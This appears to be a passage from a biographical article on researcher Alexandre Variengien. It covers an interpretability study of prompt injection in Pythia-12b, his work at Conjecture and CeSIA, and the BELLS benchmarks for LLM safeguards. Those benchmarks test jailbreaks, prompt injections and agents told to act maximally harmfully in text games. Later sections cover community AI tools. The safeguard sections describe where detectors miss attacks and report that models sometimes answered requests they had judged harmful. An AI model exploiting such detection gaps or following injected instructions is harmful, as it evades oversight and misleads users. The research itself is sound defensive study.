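The defence lowered Pythia-12b's accuracy by a point or two in the cases where it had been doing well. One reader of the post was surprised that the defence worked, because the injected text sits in the story and the patch replaces only the question. Variengien guessed that the model treats the injected text as part of the request, so it looks for whatever came after "the next story is in" instead of the city of the story. On this account, the patch works because it restores the original question.

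The patch is still far from a practical defence. All the prompts asked the same question, so the operator has to know in advance what the model should be doing. The patch also can't ensure that the model reads the story correctly, and the pair didn't compare it with other defences.

In a related experiment, Variengien and Winsor made the injected text name the correct city and tried to tell whether the model had answered from the story or from the injection. Their technique failed in most cases. This gap is significant because one of their reasons for looking inside models was that a right answer can come from an untrustworthy process.

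### Conjecture's strategy and his own

Variengien arrived at Conjecture believing it was pursuing a technical agenda called CoEm, short for cognitive emulation. What he saw there didn't fit that description, so in the summer of 2023 he wrote an internal document to work out the company's reasoning. He published an edited version on 6 February 2024 as "My guess at Conjecture's vision: triggering a narrative bifurcation", after leaving the company and co-founding CeSIA. He meant the document as an "ideological Turing test", an account of other people's views that they would accept as their own. Staff at Conjecture liked it and commented on a draft.

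The opening sections give his view of how groups shape the future. People in a group share a story about where things are going, and that story determines what feels like doing nothing. For example, a researcher who makes AI more capable doesn't feel that she is making a choice when she goes to work, but she would if she stayed home. Variengien thought that the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, had set this kind of default for everyone else. Earlier societies could recover from the side effects of their stories, but a mistake by this small community could affect the whole world.

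He then reconstructed Conjecture's position, but warned that he didn't necessarily agree with all of it. The company saw the default path as Russian roulette, because developers were building systems they didn't understand and adding safety measures afterwards. Conjecture therefore wanted to cause a "narrative bifurcation" by promoting a second story about AI development loudly enough that people would see the default as one option among several. This was also why it had doubts about organisations that test models for dangerous abilities. Such tests might add some safety, but they could also make an inadequate plan look sufficient.

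Conjecture's technical agenda, CoEm, followed from the same reasoning. Its goal was to break an AI's reasoning into small steps that people could verify, and to keep the opaque part of the system as small as possible. This would probably make the system more expensive or less capable, a drawback known as the alignment tax. Conjecture accepted a high tax, while most safety researchers try to keep it low because otherwise no laboratory would adopt their methods.

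A commenter objected that some developers would keep building opaque systems, which would be more powerful than anything built under CoEm. Variengien replied that the agenda assumed enough progress in international governance to stop anyone from building a competitive but unsafe AI. He added that if laboratories adopt only the easiest safety measures, these might not be enough. His reasoning holds if such enforcement exists, but he didn't say how likely that was.

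Other commenters objected to the confrontational approach. One argued that Conjecture's pessimism was a minority view even among safety researchers, and that a small group shouldn't take drastic steps that most reasonable people consider dangerous. They also complained that the post used the company's language without showing that its story would make the world safer. Another commenter thought that tests of dangerous abilities could provide the strongest evidence for a pause in AI development, which is almost the opposite of Conjecture's worry.

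Variengien's own main criticism was that a company working alone on a new story might have nobody to correct it. He considered this Conjecture's most important challenge and thought it could well make the strategy fail. His example was Anthropic, which was founded in the name of safety but, in his view, then contributed to the race. Still, he found the idea of a narrative bifurcation useful well beyond Conjecture. Writing the document had also convinced him that technical work mattered much less than he had thought.

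He had been more open to partial technical measures in an essay he co-wrote three weeks earlier, *The case for training frontier AIs on Sumerian-only corpus*. It proposes training a scientific AI only on texts translated into Sumerian. A weaker AI would translate its medical findings into English and refuse to translate anything else, so that the stronger system couldn't easily manipulate people. Variengien and his co-authors didn't vouch for this exact design, but they were serious about the principle behind it, that developers control what an AI learns and can add imperfect layers of protection until the risk is acceptable.

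## What did he do at CeSIA, and what has he done since?

CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences, a French non-profit that started in January 2022 and worked on AI safety, biological risks and climate change. Its AI safety unit ran ten-day bootcamps called ML4Good, taught accredited university courses and hosted hackathons. Dana, Segerie and Berthet report in *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit* that the unit had reached 700 students by June 2023, and that about 30 were already turning towards careers in the field. Many of the students it trained couldn't find a first internship, so the unit planned to offer research positions itself and was looking into opening a laboratory in Paris.

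According to its funding page, CeSIA planned to do technical research, train researchers and raise awareness of AI risks among policymakers and the public. The five members of the founding team were Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (executive director), Variengien (head of research), Florent Berthet (head of operations), Manuel Bimich (head of strategy) and Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University (part-time scientific director). They budgeted about $338,000 for the first year and had already raised $150,000, which covered Variengien's salary.

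The sources disagree about when all this began and how long he stayed.

| Source | Date given | His role |
|---|---|---|
| Variengien's homepage | December 2023 to July 2024 | Co-founder and researcher |
| CeSIA's announcement of December 2024 | Created in March 2024 | Co-founder and collaborator |
| CeSIA's funding page | Established in May 2024 | Head of research |
| OECD profile, in copies from June 2025 and January 2026 | None | Co-founder and head of research |

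The three starting dates may refer to different stages, since CeSIA was part of EffiSciences for a time before becoming a separate non-profit. The OECD profile is almost certainly out of date, because by June 2025 Variengien had spent eight months at the EU AI Office and left for San Francisco.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, asked on the funding page how worried the founders were about being spread too thin, since advocacy, research and training were very different things for a small new group to attempt at once. Berthet agreed that CeSIA might have to narrow its work later, but wanted to try several approaches first to see which had the most impact. He added that more than 15 volunteers were helping, and that the research needed few people and gave CeSIA something to offer the public institutions it hoped to influence. Nanda also suggested mentioning the IOI paper in Variengien's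 biography, because he thought it was great work.

CeSIA moved towards policy. By early 2026, Segerie was leading a team of seven working on French policy, the EU's AI Act and a campaign for international "red lines" on AI. In May 2026, CeSIA said its goal was to replace companies' voluntary commitments with binding ones.

### Testing the safeguard instead of the model

Variengien's main project at CeSIA was BELLS, short for Benchmarks for the Evaluation of LLM Safeguards. A safeguard is a separate system that checks a language model's inputs and outputs for signs of misuse or failure. In *BELLS*, Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) pointed out that researchers had written many tests for language models but few for safeguards. They thought a company's figures for its own product were no basis for comparing safeguards, so outsiders should test them.

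Diego Dorn and Variengien contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Segerie and Corruble. Variengien says he led the project, while CeSIA calls Dorn the project's main contributor.

BELLS supplies traces, which are records of everything that went into and came out of a model, and scores the safeguard's assessment of them, whereas a test for a language model supplies prompts and scores the answers. The two can give quite different results. For example, a model may refuse a dangerous request that the safeguard failed to detect.

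Because people keep discovering new failures after a product is released, Dorn and colleagues proposed three kinds of test. Established failure tests use existing datasets of known problems, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Emerging failure tests cover recently discovered problems that the makers of a safeguard probably haven't prepared for. Independent testers could keep some of these tests private so that nobody can train a safeguard on them. Next-gen architecture tests are for AI agents, which take many actions in a row. Each of these tests comes with a simple agent, records of it behaving well and badly, and a basic detector to show that the bad behavior can be detected.

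The 2024 paper includes one finished test, for agents. It uses MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventure games in which every scene is rated for harms such as lying or injury. The team had a language model play the games, telling it either to act ethically or to do as much wrong as possible. They recorded 200 games, half under each instruction, totalling 18.5 million words, and removed the instruction from the records.

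Their basic detector then had to identify which instruction the agent had received. After 80 steps it scored 0.97 on a measure where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.5. A game lasts only about a hundred steps, so a warning at that point would come late. The detector also detects bad instructions rather than harm, and an agent could do harm without one. In the game *Death Collector*, even an agent trying to behave well had few harmless options.

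Dorn and colleagues learned more from the difficulties. An agent may make a promise at step 3 and break it at step 30, and neither step looks wrong by itself. A detector also has to take into account what else the agent could have done, since sometimes every option is harmful. GPT-4 was already good at moderating ordinary text, but in the team's early experiments it wasn't good at supervising agents in complex games.

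The paper left testing existing safeguards for later. In its December 2024 announcement, CeSIA reported that every safeguard it had tested on jailbreaks had a detection rate below 34.2% on at least one dataset. This describes each safeguard's worst result rather than its average, but an attacker needs only one weakness. According to the OECD catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, the project also covers detectors of hallucinations, false statements that a model makes up.

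### What CeSIA found after he left

Variengien did not co-author either of the two later studies. The first, *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), compared five specialised safeguards with general language models that were simply asked whether a prompt was harmful. The general models did better, and none of the five products was good enough for high-stakes use. The title refers to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise.

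The specialised products seemed to react to the form of a prompt more than its content. Some flagged anything that looked like a jailbreak, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe, but missed dangerous questions asked plainly. Mariaccia and colleagues found that the general models' behaviour did not always match their own judgements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was inconsistent on about 30% of prompts, for instance by answering a question it had classed as harmful. Mistral Large and Grok-2 were inconsistent on more than half.

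A larger study, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), changed the conclusion. It tested 33 safeguards from 17 developers and measured speed and cost as well as accuracy. The table shows some of the results. A false alarm is a harmless prompt that the safeguard flags.

| Task | Safeguard | Type | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% |
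| Harmful requests | gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% |
| Jailbreaks | Lakera Guard | Specialised | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Jailbreaks | GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% |
| Prompt injections | PIGuard | Specialised | 92.1% | 0.3% |

The best specialised safeguards now matched the best general models on plainly harmful requests and were several times faster. They also did better on prompt injections, of which no general model detected more than 69.2%. General models kept their advantage only on jailbreaks, mainly because they raised fewer false alarms. Newer or larger models rarely caught more jailbreaks than their predecessors, but most flagged fewer harmless prompts.

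Part of the change may come from differences in the design of the two studies. In 2025 the team also gave plain harmful requests to products made for detecting jailbreaks, arguing that a filter in real use has to handle everything. Waibl and colleagues ran each specialised product only on its main task. The products had also changed in the meantime.

The false alarms for jailbreaks also need careful interpretation, because they come from harmless requests that the researchers had rewritten as jailbreaks, which ordinary users seldom write. A reader of the 2025 results had already objected that blocking such prompts does little damage, and that safeguards should be judged by how many very harmful questions they catch while rarely disturbing real users. Neither study used real traffic, so their results can't settle whether this objection is right.

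Waibl and colleagues also found an error that could affect other tests of this kind. A small model from the French company Mistral at first scored about 97%, far ahead of the rest, on data that included requests written by another Mistral model. They suspected that it was recognising the other model's style. After they had the machine-written requests paraphrased, its score fell to 94%, while the other scores barely changed.

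Neither successor tests safeguards for agents, which was the one part of BELLS that Variengien and his co-authors had built in 2024.

### Brussels and San Francisco

In July 2024, his last month at CeSIA by his own dates, Variengien published an article on the OECD's website about the government institutes that several countries were setting up to study AI safety. In *AI Safety Institutes*, Variengien and Martinet (2024) argued that these institutes should evaluate AI systems, do basic research and share what they learned. They expected sharing to be difficult because results can be commercially sensitive or affect national security. They also doubted that the access companies offered voluntarily would always be enough for a thorough evaluation. They noted that the EU's AI Office was in a stronger position because it has a legal right to extensive access and can impose sanctions.

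Variengien joined that office's AI safety unit in October 2024. Until May 2025 he helped prepare the enforcement of the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.

He then spent June to October 2025 as a fellow at PIBBSS, a programme that applies ideas about biological and social systems to AI safety. He says he studied alternative ways of integrating AI with human society there. He wrote a science-fiction story about a future in which technical progress centres on human connection, and an essay on what he calls thick practice.

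### Thick practice

Variengien uses the term "thick practice" for the deep skill, taste and community that form around some tools. His main example is the guitar. A beginner needs weeks of effort to play one complete song and years to play well, and players have developed separate traditions, such as flamenco and classical, with their own ideas of good technique. A calculator solves a clear problem and takes little learning, so the practice around it is thin.

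A tool can do many things without being thick. A computer can do almost anything, but that generality gives its user no direction. People become experts in something narrower that runs on it, such as a programming language or a video editor. Variengien thinks chatbots have the same problem. They're so general that users fall back on the habits of ordinary conversation, and there are few communities where people improve their skills together. He names two exceptions. One is a small group of enthusiasts who have spent thousands of hours exploring how language models behave outside their usual role as assistants. The other is the community around ComfyUI, a program in which users build images by connecting processing steps on a canvas.

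The most ambitious part of the essay is about values. Variengien borrowed the word "thick" from moral philosophy, where a thick concept such as cruelty both describes an act and judges it. He argues that a practice also has two inseparable sides, the ability to do something and the taste to tell whether it's good. A guitarist learns both to play a clean note and to hear one, and a programmer who has untangled bad code learns to care about clean code. Over the years this taste affects which projects people choose and how they see themselves. He compares the result to what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls a transformative experience, one that changes a person's values in ways they could hardly have imagined beforehand. Paul's standard example is becoming a parent, and Variengien thinks mastering a craft can change someone as much, though more slowly.

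He argues that AI tools meant to help society should help people develop new kinds of expertise instead of trying to make problems disappear. Communities of practitioners could develop new standards and vocabulary, which might then spread, much as Wikipedia grew from an experiment into a standard source of information. He accepts that many useful practices need no AI at all.

The argument about values is persuasive for music and programming, but it creates a problem for the plan. If people can't foresee how a practice will change them, the designer of a new tool can't easily foresee it either, and the tool may encourage bad values.

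One reader objected, on more practical grounds, that AI changes so quickly that any skill may be useless after the next release. The reader thought someone could already build a rich musical instrument with AI, but nobody would spend years practising on it. On this view, only products that make a finished song on request benefit users before the technology changes.

Variengien agreed that the pace of change makes deep practice harder, but he thought it was still possible. Professional programmers often learn a new language or framework every two to four years, and security experts have to apply their way of thinking to every new technology. Skill with AI could be more like theirs than like a violinist's muscle memory. A stable interface could also protect users from changes in the models underneath, as ComfyUI partly does, though he conceded that better image models might make many of its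 techniques obsolete.

The reply shows that some expertise survives rapid change. But programmers move between languages that have a lot in common, and the new language doesn't do the programming for them, whereas a better AI model may take over the task the user had learned to do.

### An exoskeleton for online communities

In November 2025 Variengien began working from Tallinn with a researcher who writes as xiq and runs Epistemic Garden, a small lab that builds AI tools for communities. Its main resource is the Community Archive, a public collection of 12 million tweets from 334 contributors, by xiq's count in *Epistemic Garden Index*. Most of the work concerns a loose group of writers known as post-rationalist Twitter, or "tpot".

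In *Exoskeletons for online communities*, Variengien and xiq (2025) argue that a large company can coordinate thousands of people, but only by fitting them to the tasks it needs done. In an online community, people follow their own interests, so their efforts rarely add up and good ideas get lost in separate conversations. The post, which is Variengien's account of xiq's vision, proposes a layer of services that would strengthen what members already do, as a physical exoskeleton strengthens its wearer's movements. The services would organise meetings, introduce people to each other, and map debates so that later discussions could build on them. AI could make the last two much easier. Variengien presents this as an opportunity to develop thick practices.

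Some of the tools existed before Variengien joined. Birdseye, which groups a person's tweets by topic and shows how the topics change over time, dates from xiq's work in February 2025. Together, Variengien and xiq tried two methods of tracing how ideas develop within the community.

For the first, they used a computer to group all the tweets by meaning and asked a language model to find a story in each group. In *Deriving strands of discourse from a single tweet*, written in December 2025, they graded the results between C+ and B−. The groups were too vague, closer to "tweets about food" than to one person's experience with a particular cuisine. The model, Gemini 3, also invented references and took jokes too seriously.

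The second method starts from a tweet that many people have quoted, on the theory that members keep returning to ideas they find useful. The pair collected the tweet's thread, the tweets quoting it, and others with a similar meaning, including earlier ones that might have influenced it. They then picked 20 tweets and wrote the story by hand. They first traced a diagram that ranked gatherings by size and duration, from talk of new communities during the Covid pandemic to people marking their own events on the diagram and founding shared neighbourhoods.

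The material didn't include Fractal NYC, a project they considered a perfect example. A reader who had tweeted about its launch explained that they had probably never uploaded their tweets, and that the project had started under another name.

They later applied the method to the 100 most-quoted tweets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated each story for coherence, development and usefulness, with three hand-analysed stories as examples. In *Discovering the postrat canon in the community archive*, xiq was pleased that the top stories were the ones an insider would expect, but listed several problems. One prolific writer accounted for 18 of the 35 highest-rated stories, while other important members were missing. An influential guide to the community scored only 4 out of 10, partly because the system rated the discussion around the guide, not the guide itself. The method also works poorly for recent tweets,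 which people haven't had time to return to.

Agreement with insiders' expectations is weak evidence that the method works, because the insiders also chose the criteria and the examples. Starting from heavily quoted tweets also selects for ideas that spread, so to learn why they did, the researchers would need to compare them with similar ideas that didn't.

Another worry was whether outsiders should be able to understand the community so easily, since many members had valued being hard to read. xiq argued that the tweets were already public and that a group that understands its own history can tell it better, but left the question open. The archive's browser extension was also collecting most of the tweets its users saw, and xiq suggested limiting the analysis to people who had agreed to be included.

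In January 2026 the laboratory turned to a tool for sharing private information securely with friends, and then to finding useful connections within groups. xiq doesn't specify Variengien's part in this. That month he still listed his work with xiq as his current position on his homepage, the latest record of his activities. He was also running Interstice Research, a consultancy that applies AI to human coordination and decision-making.
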